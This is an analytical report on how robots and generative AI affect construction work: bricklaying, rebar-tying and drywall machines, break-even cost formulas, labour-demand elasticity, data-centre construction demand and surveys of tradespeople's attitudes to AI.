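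SAM, a bricklaying robot arm from the US company Construction Robotics, picks up bricks, spreads mortar on them and places them in straight runs of wall. A mason works beside it, finishing the joints and building the corners, and a labourer keeps it supplied. In 2015 the company put its output at 800 to 1,200 bricks a day, against about 500 for a mason. If two people tend the machine, it lays 400 to 600 bricks per person per day, compared with about 330 for two masons who share a labourer. Labour productivity would then be 20% to 80% higher, not counting the cost of the robot.

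Ironworkers spend hours bent over, tying reinforcing bar, the steel inside concrete, with wire where the bars cross. TyBot, from Advanced Construction Robotics, hangs from a gantry that travels along a bridge deck. Its cameras find the crossings and its arm ties them. The maker says it ties more than 1,000 an hour, which is faster than anyone ties by hand. But ironworkers still carry and space the bars, and tie enough crossings to hold the mat in place before the machine starts.

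If a deck takes 100 hours of labour, 60 to place the reinforcing bars and 40 to tie them, a robot that ties nine in ten crossings saves 36 hours. If an operator watches it for eight hours, the net saving is 28%. A robot twice as fast would halve the operator's time but raise the saving only to 32%, because most of the labour is in placing the bars.

The share of drywall finishing that robots could take is harder to judge because much of the time is spent waiting for compound to dry. A taper covers the joints between sheets, lets the compound dry, adds more and sands it smooth. The US company Canvas makes a machine that sprays the compound over a wall and later sands it, while a worker moves and directs it. Tapers still apply the tape and finish corners and awkward spots. Canvas has advertised about two days for work that usually takes around a week. Some of the time saved comes from having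 fewer coats to dry, so the machine shortens the schedule by more than it cuts the hours people work.

Earthmoving has the longest record of automation. Barnard notes that autonomous machines are common in large-scale mining but looked many years away from use on ordinary building sites. Mining machines make long hauls over roads that the mining company controls and can close to people, whereas a contractor digging foundations in a city has to deal with buried gas pipes, pedestrians and a hole that keeps changing shape. Building sites more commonly use guidance software, which compares the position of the bucket or blade with a digital design and helps the operator hold the right depth. The operator stays in the cab, although fewer people may need to stand in the trench checking levels.

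### What generative models add to robot control

A conventional robot follows a path that an engineer has programmed. If a wall is two centimetres from its programmed position, the arm goes to the wrong place unless someone has added a sensor and a rule for that case. Writing such rules is affordable for a weld that a car factory repeats thousands of times, but rarely for a single stairwell.

Generative models replace many of those rules with learned predictions. A common type, the vision-language-action model, starts with a model trained on huge numbers of images and texts, which developers then train on recordings of robots at work. It takes the current camera images and an instruction such as "sand the joint above the door", and generates the next short sequence of movements. The robot carries them out, the cameras take new images and the cycle repeats. Another type generates a video of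 what should happen next and works out the movements from that.

The Toyota Research Institute compared a general pretrained model, adapted to each task, with models trained only on that task, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. Rivière and Denain report that the general model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. They also describe language models used to plan what needs doing and track progress on a long job. On a building site, such a model could turn "finish the second-floor corridor" into an ordered list of joints, while a separate model controls the robot's arm.

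Sartor and colleagues point out that installation, programming and maintenance are major barriers to using robots, even compared with the price of the hardware. If a foreman can instruct a robot directly instead of hiring a programmer, the main gain may be lower setup costs.

As of February 2026, though, robots were still far worse than tradespeople at fiddly tasks. Autonomous robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. In one set of difficult household tasks, including turning a key in a lock, models from the US company Physical Intelligence succeeded about 52% of the time on average, with under nine hours of task-specific training data for most tasks. Another system inserted rigid computer connectors successfully every time but took 27 seconds for each one. No robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a cramped computer case. An electrician working in a crowded junction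 box faces many of the same difficulties, including flexible wires, poor visibility and little room for a hand.

Small failure rates also compound over a job. If a robot gets each step right 95% of the time and failures are independent, it completes ten steps in a row only 60% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 90%. Some mistakes, such as a loose electrical connection behind plaster, may go unnoticed for years, so somebody has to test the work.

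### Why a building site is harder than a warehouse

Rivière and Denain identify transfer, the ability to handle objects and places that were not in the training, as the main bottleneck. Warehouse owners can avoid much of the problem by controlling the lighting, marking the floors and keeping people out, and picking robots there are over 99% reliable. A building contractor can't do the same, because the robot works in the structure that the crew is still building.

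The ground on a building site may be mud in the morning and a trench by the afternoon. If a concrete floor is slightly out of level, a robot that takes its heights from the drawings will work at the wrong height. A carpenter notices the gap and cuts a packing piece to fill it. The robot needs to measure the floor, decide whether to follow the drawing or the slab, and allow for what the next trade will accept.

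Other trades also get in a robot's way. Plumbers leave pipe across the corridor, electricians hang cables where the arm needs to swing, and a robot that works safely near people has to slow down or stop when they come close. A drywall robot must also fit through doorways and into the hoist, and someone has to move it to each floor, set it up, clean it and take it away.

Short runs of work make these problems worse. A long warehouse wall may keep a bricklaying machine busy for a week, but a bathroom has only a few square metres of tiling, interrupted by a window, a drain and a door. A faster machine, from Hilti or any other maker, would not make these runs longer.

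### When a robot pays

A contractor compares the cost of the job done by the usual crew with the cost done by the machine and the people it still needs. Let *F* be the cost of getting the robot to the job and ready, $c$ the crew's cost per unit and $r$ the running cost per unit with the robot, including its attendants. The robot is cheaper only above a break-even quantity:

$$Q^* = \frac{F}{c - r}$$

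In an illustrative example, a bricklaying crew costs $1,000 a day and lays 1,000 bricks, or $1 a brick. A robot costs $900 a day to rent and $600 a day for the workers beside it, and lays 2,500 bricks a day on a long wall, or 60 cents a brick. Transport and set-up cost another $4,000. The robot saves 40 cents a brick, so it breaks even at 10,000 bricks.

| Job | Usual crew | Robot and attendants |
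|---|---|---|
| Small house, 8,000 bricks | $8,000 | $8,800 |
| Break-even, 10,000 bricks | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Long walls, 40,000 bricks | $40,000 | $28,000 |
| Many windows, 40,000 bricks, 1,500 a day | $40,000 | $44,000 |

In the last row, windows cut the robot's output to 1,500 bricks a day. Its running cost rises to $1 a brick, the same as the crew's, so it never earns back the set-up cost, however large the job. A contractor who relied on the machine's top speed would have expected to save $12,000 but would have lost $4,000.

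By the same formula, if a generative model cut the set-up cost from $4,000 to $1,000, the break-even quantity would fall from 10,000 bricks to 2,500, and the robot would become worthwhile for the small house. However, part of the set-up cost is for a lorry and a crane, which software would do little to reduce.

Higher wages make the robot more competitive, but only to a limited extent, because it needs workers too. If wages rise by 20%, the crew's cost rises to $1.20 a brick and the robot's to about 65 cents. Assuming half of the set-up cost is labour, the break-even quantity then falls to about 8,000 bricks, just enough to make the robot worthwhile on the small house. A 20% cut in the cost of the machine and its transport, with wages unchanged, would lower the break-even quantity slightly more, to about 7,600 bricks.

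Evidence that employers respond to wages in this way comes from factories. *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who followed roughly 240,000 US manufacturing firms from 1992 to 2021 and identified robot users from their imports of machines. A 10% higher minimum wage went with a roughly 8% higher likelihood of adopting robots, relative to the average rate. If 10 firms in 1,000 would otherwise have adopted a robot, about 11 would at the higher wage. The estimate was almost the same, 8.4%, when they compared firms in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, which makes differences between local economies a less likely explanation.

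Building firms probably respond less than factories do. A factory robot can work at the same station all year, but a site robot stands idle between contracts and in bad weather. A small contractor can let a labourer go when the work runs out, but must keep repaying the loan on a robot. Renting a robot, or hiring a specialist subcontractor who takes one from site to site, partly avoids these problems.

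Rivière and Denain estimate that Stretch, a mobile robot that Boston Dynamics sells for unloading boxes in warehouses, costs $300,000 to $500,000. Spread over five years, the purchase alone costs $60,000 to $100,000 a year. The median US construction labourer working full time earns about $47,000 a year, so a robot at that price has to do the work of well over one labourer to save money.

A robot's longer working hours may not make up for its slowness. Rivière and Denain argue that a robot working 20 hours a day compensates for being slower at each task. But in 20 hours, a robot three times slower than a person would do about 6.7 hours' worth of human work, which is less than an eight-hour shift, and one ten times slower would do two hours' worth. Few contractors could run noisy machines all night beside occupied homes. Single-purpose machines such as TyBot avoid the problem because they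 are fast at their one task.

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimate that, across the whole economy, robots would take 40 years to become cheaper than people for 10% of tasks if prices keep falling at the past rate of about 3% a year, a total fall of about 70%. 최 reports that with a further price cut of 20%, the share would reach only 0.8% of working hours.

The calculation holds wages and job content fixed, though a separate scenario assumes that progress accelerates. In the welding example, a machine that costs five times as much as the worker would take about 53 years to match the worker's cost if its own cost fell by 3% a year. If welders' wages also rose by 2% a year, it would take about 32 years. Both figures are probably too short for a given level of technology, because they assume that the whole cost falls at the same rate, even though part of it is the labour of supervising the machine.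 They could be far too long if a robot learned to move the parts and climb the ladder.

### Moving the work to a factory

Contractors can also move work off site to places that suit robots. In prefabrication, a factory makes roof trusses, wall panels, concrete stairs, racks of pipework or whole bathrooms, and a smaller crew fits them together on site. The factory has level floors, fixed stations and one trade at a time. This lets robots do the work that they can do only in places designed around them, so the 34% figure is more relevant to prefabrication than to building sites.

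Prefabrication also changes the break-even calculation, because the factory sets its machines up once for hundreds of similar units. Simple automation may be enough, since a saw that cuts timber to a digital list or a table that nails the same panel all day needs no generative model. Such a model could still help turn an architect's drawings into cutting lists or let a robot handle panels that differ slightly.

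When building work moves off site, much of it goes to other people rather than to machines. Suppose a bathroom takes 80 hours of trade labour on site, while a factory-made one takes 45 hours in the factory and eight to install. The site loses 72 hours of work. Machines and better organisation save 27 of those hours, and factory workers do the other 45, possibly in another region and at a different rate of pay. A tiler whose contractor switches to these bathrooms loses the work whether it goes to a machine or a factory worker, but a measure of robots on building sites would not include this loss.

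A factory that makes buildings has to be paid for even when orders fall, whereas a conventional contractor can hire fewer subcontractors. Katerra, a US company that raised about $2 billion to industrialise construction, filed for bankruptcy in 2021. In Britain, the modular housebuilder Ilke Homes went into administration in 2023, and the insurer Legal & General stopped production at its own modular housing factory the same year. Transport also limits the size of each unit, and local rules limit how far a design can be repeated.

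## How AI changes the number of jobs in the trades

Chatbots, robots and factory-made bathrooms can reduce the hours a project takes without cutting jobs by the same proportion, because cheaper building may lead customers to order more work. AI also creates jobs for the tradespeople who build its data centres. And it may push young people and former office workers towards the trades, where they would compete with existing workers.

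### Hours saved on site

Suppose builders put up 100 houses a year and each house takes 1,000 hours of site labour, or 100,000 hours in all. A new tool cuts this to 950 hours a house, a saving of 5%. If wages make up 40% of the cost of a house, the cost falls by 2%. If builders pass all of that on to buyers, who then order 1% more houses, builders put up 101 houses and need 95,950 hours, so the labour they need falls by about 4% rather than 5%.

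The general version uses three quantities. The share of site hours that the tool saves is φ, and labour's share of the cost of building is *s*. The price elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by 1%. Hours per building fall by φ, the price falls by φ*s*, and orders rise by ηφ*s*. Labour demand after the change, relative to before, is

$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = (1-\varphi)(1+\eta s \varphi)$$

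Multiplying this out gives a term in φ², which is tiny when φ is small. Without it,

$$\frac{\Delta L}{L} \approx -\varphi(1-\eta s)$$

In the example, φ is 5%, *s* is 0.4 and η is 0.5, so labour demand falls by 5% × (1 − 0.2), or 4%. It would not fall if η were 1/*s*, which is 2.5 here. This condition is hard to meet, because a 2% cut in price would have to increase building by 5%.

| Price elasticity (η) | Labour 40% of price | Labour 20% of price |
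|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5% | −5% |
| 0.5 | −4% | −4.5% |
| 1 | −3% | −4% |
| 2.5 | 0 | −2.5% |

The lower labour share may be more realistic for a new house, because the buyer's price includes land, and tools used on site don't reduce its cost.

The elasticity of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the true figure must vary a lot between kinds of work. A family with a leaking roof will replace it at almost any price, so η is close to zero, while a family thinking about an extension may go ahead if the quote drops. A single contractor faces a much higher elasticity than the industry does, because a firm that cuts its price wins jobs from its competitors. So the first firms to use a tool may take on more people while the trade as a whole shrinks, and a study that compares adopters with other firms could mistake the adopters' growth for growth in the whole trade.

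The formula assumes that the tool is free, that contractors pass on the whole saving, that wages stay the same and that the tool changes nothing else about how firms build. If the tool costs half as much as the wages it saves, the price falls by 1% instead of 2% and labour demand falls by 4.5%. The result is the same if the tool is free but contractors keep half the saving as profit.

It also assumes that every trade saves the same share of its hours. If only electricians save 5% of their hours, and their wages are 5% of the cost of a building, the price falls by 0.25% and orders rise by about 0.1%. Electricians then lose 4.9% of their hours, and every other trade gains 0.1%. A trade that accounts for a small part of the cost gets almost no protection from lower prices, because most of the extra work goes to other trades.

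The electrician's week described earlier gives a φ of 2.5% with a plain chatbot and 11% if good software halves the time for every exposed task. With *s* at 0.4 and η at 0.5, labour demand would fall by 2% in the first case and 9% in the second. The factory-made bathroom cuts the site trades' hours by 90% but everyone's combined hours by only 34%, so φ for prefabrication depends on whose hours are counted. Savings that large need the exact expression, not the approximation.

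Factories have used robots the longest, but studies of how industrial robots affect employment have reached opposing conclusions, as Anthropic notes. Construction probably has a lower η than manufacturing because a bricklaying firm that cuts its costs can't export its work as a car plant can.

### Retirements and vacancies

A 4% fall in labour demand need not mean that anyone loses a job, because retirements could absorb it. BLS counts about 582,000 electricians employed in construction, so 4% is about 23,300 jobs. Roughly 20,000 electricians will retire each year over the next decade, according to Quartz, though that figure may cover union members only. A one-off 4% fall would therefore equal about 14 months of retirements. Across construction, roughly one in five workers are 55 or older. If they retire evenly over ten years, about 2% of the workforce will leave each year, and a 4% fall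 would equal two years of retirements. If AI is adopted gradually over a decade, the same fall would equal a fifth of the retirements in that time.

There would then be fewer openings for people who have not yet entered the trades. A contractor who replaces only four of every five retiring carpenters lays nobody off but takes on fewer apprentices, and layoff counts don't include people who never get an apprenticeship. Retirements also offset job losses only within the same trade. A 30-year-old taper replaced by a machine cannot take a retiring electrician's job without years of training.

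The formula describes how much labour firms want. Employment follows it only when firms can hire enough workers, and many can't. A quarter of contractors in AGC's 2026 survey had 11 or more unfilled craft positions, and 42% said that shortages of their own or their subcontractors' workers had delayed projects. A firm that is ten electricians short and saves ten electricians' worth of hours finishes its late projects sooner and employs as many people as before, so vacancies fall before employment does. In housebuilding, where work has been shrinking, the same saving is more likely to reduce employment.

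### Demand from data centres

A single data centre can need up to 1,500 workers at the peak of construction, according to Fortune (2026). Chmura, a labour-data company, cites a workforce study estimating that each building takes 18 to 36 months to construct and needs 0.7 to 2.0 workers per megawatt of capacity at the peak. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus built all at once would employ 700 to 2,000 people at its peak.

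Construction jobs at a data centre end when it is finished, so employment in the trades depends on how much developers are currently building, not on how many data centres exist. It grows only while construction is increasing. If developers start 20 buildings a year, and each employs 500 people for two years, 20,000 people have work. Doubling the starts to 40 a year eventually adds 20,000 jobs. Staying at 40 adds no more, and returning to 20 eliminates the added jobs.

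Spending on data centres has accelerated so far. *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September* (Obando, 2026) cites figures from the contractors' association Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC) showing that this spending rose 8.6% in September 2026 and had grown at an annualised rate of 217% since May. That is growth of about 47% in four months.

KPMG points out that official statistics count data centres as office construction. The Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) puts private office construction at an annual rate of $145.6 billion, 39.5% more than a year earlier and $30 billion more than in May. If data centres account for all of the increase since May, and grew by 47%, they have reached roughly $95 billion a year, or a little over 4% of all construction spending. Oxford Economics had forecast a 4.5% share for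 2030.

The rest of the industry has been shrinking. In September, total construction spending was 2.7% lower than a year earlier, before adjusting for prices. Residential spending was down 8.8% and private factory construction 17.9%. The fall in factory building ($37 billion a year) nearly offset the rise in private offices ($41 billion), and housing lost twice as much as either. Data-centre spending jumped again in October while factory spending fell (Obando, 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*). Ken Simonson, AGC's chief economist, said that other projects were "being held back".

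Data centres may be holding back other construction. ABC's economist Anirban Basu argues, as Fortune reported, that they are often more lucrative for construction firms and so worsen labour shortages on apartments, factories and healthcare buildings. In AGC's survey, 55% of firms had seen at least one project other than a data centre cancelled, postponed or scaled back in six months. Firms most often blamed rising costs (34%), followed by financing that was unavailable or too expensive (27%). Higher wages on data centres could explain some of the rising costs but not the financing problems. So some data centre jobs are new and others come at the expense of projects that would otherwise have gone ahead, but nobody has measured the split.

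### What contractors report

AGC ran its 2026 survey with NCCER, a construction education and research organisation. It found that 28% of firms had worked on a data centre in the past year. Of firms reporting on the effects of these projects, 58% said the projects had increased competition for skilled workers, 49% reported pressure on wages, 36% found positions harder to fill and 30% had more turnover. AGC describes this group once as firms reporting on the effects and once as firms that worked on data centres. If the second description is right, the 58% is about 16% of all firms surveyed.

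Electricians were the hardest craft workers to find. Of firms with openings for electricians, 81% had difficulty filling them, compared with 77% for heating and cooling technicians and 76% for concrete workers. The small differences suggest that data centres explain only part of the difficulty, since concrete workers are needed on all kinds of projects and were nearly as hard to hire.

But more firms had made sizeable cuts to their headcount that year (37%) than sizeable additions. Growth was concentrated in big companies. Among firms with revenue above $500 million, 79% had increased their headcount by at least 5%. Large contractors also reported the strongest effects from data centres. A small framing contractor may get no work from data centres but still have to match the wages that larger firms pay.

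All the respondents are employers, and when they call a job hard to fill, they mean at the pay and conditions they offer. Their answers can't show whether higher pay would have solved the problem. AGC also has an interest in the result, since it uses the survey to ask governments for more training money and for legal routes into the industry for foreign-born workers. But 55% of firms had raised base pay for hourly craft workers by more than they had the year before, which supports their complaints. And 42% said that new hires failed to turn up or quit soon after starting, so firms lack people who want the job as well as people who can do it.

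ABC estimates that the industry needs 349,000 net new workers in 2026. Construction payrolls grew by about 72,000 between December 2025 and October 2026, a fifth of that number, so the estimate is better read as a model's output than as a count of open jobs. *Google data center lead says 'hundreds of thousands' of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips for data centres, predicting that the skilled crafts will need to keep "doubling" every year.

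### Jobs and pay in the official figures

BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows a similar divide in payroll employment over the year to October 2026.

| Part of the industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonresidential specialty trades | 2,847,500 | 2,948,600 | +3.6% |
| Nonresidential building | 918,300 | 952,600 | +3.7% |
| Heavy and civil engineering | 1,183,500 | 1,212,700 | +2.5% |
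| Residential building | 925,300 | 920,900 | −0.5% |
| Residential specialty trades | 2,368,200 | 2,332,400 | −1.5% |
| **All construction** | **8,243,000** | **8,367,000** | **+1.5%** |

Specialty trade contractors on nonresidential projects, such as electrical and plumbing firms, added 101,000 jobs, about four-fifths of the industry's net gain. Data centres and their power supply are the most likely source of much of this growth. These firms also build hospitals, shops and factories, but factory and shop building fell over the year, while office building (which includes data centres) and power projects grew strongly. These job figures cover everyone on a contractor's payroll. Employment of construction workers below supervisor level rose by 86,000, or 1.4%.

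A boom in data centres does not guarantee an overall rise in construction jobs. ABC calculated that spending on data centres rose 32% in the first ten months of 2025, compared with the same period of 2024. Yet total construction employment fell by 4,000 over 2025, according to AGC's analysis of revised government data. Only half of US metropolitan areas added construction jobs in the year covered by AGC's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026). Houston gained the most jobs and Atlanta lost the most.

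Average hourly earnings in construction rose 4.7% in the year to October 2026, compared with 3.1% for all private employees. Among workers below supervisor level, they rose 5.2% in construction and 3.3% across the private sector. The working week for these construction workers grew from 39.8 to 40.1 hours, so employers were not cutting hours instead of jobs. Unemployment among construction workers was 3.6%.

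Data centres are one explanation for the higher pay, and immigration policy is another. In late 2025, construction employment was falling while unemployment stayed low and pay rose faster. ABC attributed this to immigration policy shrinking the workforce, according to Texas Contractor, a trade magazine. In AGC's survey, 16% of firms said that subcontractors had lost workers to immigration enforcement, and 12% said that workers had left or not shown up because of actual or rumoured raids.

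Employment data can help show whether pay is rising because of stronger demand, which adds jobs, or a smaller workforce, which reduces them. Nonresidential trades gained jobs over the year to October, which suggests stronger demand. Residential trades, which probably employ many of the immigrant drywall installers and roofers, lost jobs, but housing demand was also falling, so the role of immigration there is hard to judge.

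Local pay gives a more direct test. Gusto's *Skilled Trade Workers Are Earning More in America’s AI Data Center Hotspots*, based on the payroll company's data on small and medium-sized employers, found that some trades earned 20% more in places with many data centres. Welders' pay had grown 12 percentage points faster there over two years. But electricians earned 2.5% less than those elsewhere, and overall growth in trade employment was about the same. Gusto suggests that the result for electricians arose because its data leave out the large union contractors that often do data-centre work at premium rates. That is plausible, but it also means that the premium had not spread to electricians at smaller firms in the same area. Oxford Economics cites reports of specialised workers doubling their wages by moving to data centres, but these workers are probably a small group.

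### What could end the boom

The boom depends on a small number of technology companies continuing to spend and on lenders continuing to finance them. ABC's model projects that the industry's need for new workers will rebound sharply in 2027, but only if interest rates fall and developers start building the data centres and industrial projects they have announced. Basu stressed these conditions, according to ENR, a construction trade magazine. At the start of 2026, contractors were already relying on few sources of growth. They expected more work on data centres and power projects, but for five other types of project, more of them expected spending to fall than to rise, compared with two types a year earlier (AGC, 2026).

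Residents object to data centres over water use, electricity demand and noise. On 3 November 2026, US voters opposed data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. Local restrictions may move projects to other counties without reducing the total, but this still affects tradespeople whose mortgages tie them to a county that loses projects. Equipment shortages can also slow the work. In AGC's survey, 29% of firms blamed delays on electrical equipment that was scarce or slow to arrive.

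If the data centre boom ended while housing was still weak, its electricians and pipefitters would be looking for work in a part of the industry that had just been cutting jobs. They might not find work outside construction either. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

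### New entrants and pay

AI could also change the supply of tradespeople. If it reduces the number of entry-level office jobs, more school leavers may choose an apprenticeship, and some office workers who lose their jobs may retrain for a trade.

Some evidence suggests that office work is becoming harder for young people to enter. Anthropic found that 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in the most exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. It found no such fall among older workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a larger effect, a 19% employment gap for the same age group, but the gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it began before generative AI.

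There is less evidence that these people are moving into the trades. Quartz reports that a fibre-installation training scheme drew 35,000 applications in its first week, but applying takes little effort and most applicants to an oversubscribed scheme never start. Fortune describes office and technology workers turning to technician jobs in data centres, which one of its sources called "almost like a white-collar trade job". These reports are anecdotal, and CITB's finding that few British site workers are studying for a construction qualification does not suggest a rush into the trades.

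In Anthropic's data, the rate at which young people started jobs with little exposure to AI stayed at about 2% a month, which weakly suggests that any who were shut out of office work were not crowding into those jobs. The category includes bartending and cooking as well as manual trades, so more young people could be starting apprenticeships even though the overall rate is flat.

Lower pay in the trades probably discourages some workers in AI-exposed jobs from switching. Before ChatGPT, the quarter of workers most exposed to AI earned 47% more on average than those with no exposure. The BLS median for an electrician working for a specialty contractor was $61,630 a year in 2025, and $59,960 for a carpenter. Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, told Fortune that a technician could make $80,000 to $90,000, well above the electrician median. A 45-year-old accountant who switched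 would start as an apprentice, earning less than the median electrician and doing harder physical work than before.

If large numbers did enter, how far could they hold pay down? Under the assumptions used for hours saved on site, a 1% rise in wages raises the price of building by *s*% and cuts orders by η*s*%, so labour demand falls by 0.2%. Suppose also that a 1% rise in pay draws 0.3% more labour out of existing workers, through longer hours or later retirement. If extra entrants raise the number of workers available by *n*%, pay has to change by

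$$\frac{\Delta w}{w} \approx -\frac{n}{\eta s + 0.3} = -\frac{n}{0.5} = -2n$$

A 1% increase in the number of electricians, about 5,800 people, would lower pay by 2% compared with what it would otherwise have been. The effect is large because customers don't order much more building when wages fall, so new workers have to compete with existing ones for jobs. The effect should be smaller over a longer period, because firms and workers have more ways to adjust.

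The earlier estimate of hours saved on site held wages fixed. If the 4% fall in labour demand also pushes pay down, the same arithmetic leaves pay 8% lower than otherwise and employment 2.4% lower. On these illustrative numbers, new technology could reduce tradespeople's pay more than their employment, especially where no union contract fixes the rate. The pay losses would be easy to miss while data centres push pay up, because pay would still rise, but by less.

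Pay in the trades is growing faster than in other industries, so new entrants have not noticeably held it down. The bigger risk is that people who start apprenticeships because electricians are scarce in 2026 will qualify together several years later. Somewhat reassuringly, BLS projections cited by Fortune show electricians' employment growing 9.5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3.1% for all occupations. Less regulated trades are quicker to enter, so pay for labourers and drywall installers could respond to new entrants sooner than pay for electricians.

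### The trades as a comparison group

Most research on AI and employment provides little direct evidence about building workers, because they usually belong to the low-exposure comparison group. Anthropic, for example, compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% with no observed exposure. The gap has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. An electrician's observed exposure, calculated earlier, was 2% or zero, so many tradespeople are probably in the unexposed group or just above it.

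If a study compares employment among office workers and people like electricians, a finding of "no effect" means only that the office workers did no worse. AI may still have affected electricians, because the comparison would show no difference if AI raised or lowered employment equally in both groups.

The comparison also misleads when AI affects the unexposed group. Suppose there are 1,000 office workers and 1,000 tradespeople, and 20 office workers lose their jobs to AI. If they stay out of work, office employment falls 2% relative to the trades. If all 20 become tradespeople, it falls about 4%, although total employment has not changed. As Meng and Chen point out in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), displaced workers who move into less exposed jobs can enlarge the measured decline.

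Data-centre jobs create a bias in the same direction, because they are extra work for tradespeople that AI has created. The bias is small for the economy as a whole. Thirty percent of US workers is about 49 million people, and all 124,000 jobs that construction added in a year equal 0.25% of that number. The bias would be much larger in a study that compared office workers only with building workers, or that looked at a single region with many data centres. A collapse in construction would have the opposite effect and could hide real damage to office jobs.

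Meng and Chen mainly examine how much harm to employment the existing results can rule out. In surveys, US workers report spending 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, so each hour of use saves roughly 0.36 hours. If employers cut employment by the full amount of time saved, it would fall by about 0.36 units for each unit of working time spent on AI, which Meng and Chen use as their benchmark. They then re-estimated the Budget Lab at Yale's comparison of more and less exposed occupations and found that the data allowed for a fall as large as 0.39, so the results can't rule out the benchmark.

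The benchmark is below that limit, so the data are compatible both with no job losses and with employers cutting an hour of employment for every hour saved. In a second comparison, based on work by the economist Bharat Chandar, the limit was 0.45 and the benchmark was 0.35. In the formula, employers cut employment by all of the saved time when η is zero, and by four-fifths of it under the illustrative values used above. The studies cannot distinguish between these cases. Meng and Chen assume that time spent on AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure and that all occupations respond alike, and they made some of their choices after seeing the results. Most of these problems do not undermine their conclusion, which is only that the estimates are imprecise.

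The effects to look for in the trades are smaller still. If chatbots save electricians 0.5% of their hours and the elasticity is 0.5, labour demand falls by 0.4%, or 2,300 jobs across the country. No national payroll series could detect a change that small. Residential specialty contractors lost 15,200 jobs in October 2026 alone, probably much more because of house sales than software.

A better test would follow contractors in the same trade and region who adopted a tool at different times, and record their hours per job, prices, orders and headcount. This would measure φ and the response of orders directly. It should also record how many apprentices each firm takes on, because a gradual loss of jobs would show up there first.

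## What construction workers object to in AI

The effect of AI tools on trade employment is still too small to show up in national statistics, but workers may object to a technology long before it eliminates any jobs. Estimates of how worried they are vary widely. PlanRadar, which sells software for documenting building projects, surveyed 1,728 construction professionals in 14 countries. According to FMJ's *Majority of construction professionals see AI as retention enabler, not job threat*, 6% named job displacement as a concern, fewer than named any other. But *Understanding Workers' Acceptance of Robotics in Construction* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23 of 40 workers interviewed on a housing project in southern China (58%) saw robots as competitors that might threaten their jobs.

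### Why the surveys disagree

Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. PlanRadar asked what concerned people about using AI tools in project management. In the UK, 57% gave accuracy and trust as their primary concern, and 29% put privacy and security near the top. A manager who worries about his job, but worries more about errors, may not be counted in the 6%.

Sawhney and Pitman, reporting for the surveyors' professional body RICS, describe a 2025 survey of people in similar jobs. In it, 44% of project managers agreed with the statement "I have concerns about the impact of AI on my own role", as did 38% of quantity surveyors and construction professionals. The two results are compatible, because some who agreed may expect their work to change rather than disappear.

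Workers also rarely mention job loss when asked open questions about AI. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked US workers in many occupations how they imagined using AI in their daily work. Of the 28% who voiced fears or other negative feelings, 23% mentioned losing their jobs, or about 6% of all respondents. Twice as many mentioned distrust of AI's accuracy or reliability.

Workers' objections also depend on which technology they are asked about. Zhang and colleagues showed the workers photos and videos of construction robots, and the project was already trying out machines for grinding concrete walls and smoothing floors. PlanRadar's respondents were thinking of paperwork, and nearly half of them spent at least 11 hours a week on tasks they thought AI could reduce. In *What is Work For?* (2026), which asked about AI in general, 40% of white-collar workers were concerned about AI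 replacing them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

Machine operators worry more about losing their jobs than construction workers as a whole, because an autonomous machine does their whole job. In a poll on autonomous machines and AI commissioned by Volvo Construction Equipment, three in five operators thought their job could become redundant, while 31% of all construction workers were anxious about their jobs (Construction Briefing, *Safety fears over new technology*, 2019).

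Workers' answers also depend on the state of the local industry. Chinese construction was in a downturn when Zhang and colleagues did their interviews, which made workers less receptive to robots. An American electrician whose employer can't fill its vacancies has less to fear from the same robots.

Many of these polls come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. PlanRadar, which sells AI products, concluded that firms could keep staff by investing in AI. Its 6% figure may still be accurate, but the company chose the question and the headline. Volvo, which sells machines, still reported plenty of fear in its poll.

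The widely repeated figure that about 60% of skilled workers believe automation threatens their roles is unusable. *AI integration and employment in construction* (Xiao and Harun, 2026) gives this figure, but elsewhere it attributes the 60% to a different source and describes it as the share of workers whom robots are expected to replace. The paper's own survey covered 350 managers and no site workers.

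### What the larger polls found

The largest recent poll of tradespeople comes from the toolmaker DEWALT (2026), which surveyed 1,730 skilled trade workers and 751 decision-makers, such as project leaders and designers, online in the US in December 2025. Only 8% said AI was part of their daily work, and 37% were piloting or researching it. Yet 90% believed it would be indispensable within five years.

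DEWALT combined tradespeople and decision-makers in these results. About 200 people, 8% of the sample, used AI daily. Even if all of them were tradespeople, they would make up only about 12% of the tradespeople surveyed. The true share of tradespeople is probably lower, because decision-makers do more of the work that AI is suited to.

Respondents named a lack of formal, job-relevant training as the main barrier, although 86% felt somewhat or very prepared to work with AI. They may have felt ready to learn or judged themselves by what they had picked up from YouTube, which 40% used to learn about AI. The finding that workers need training suited DEWALT, which announced an AI training pilot and a $75,000 donation for training along with the results.

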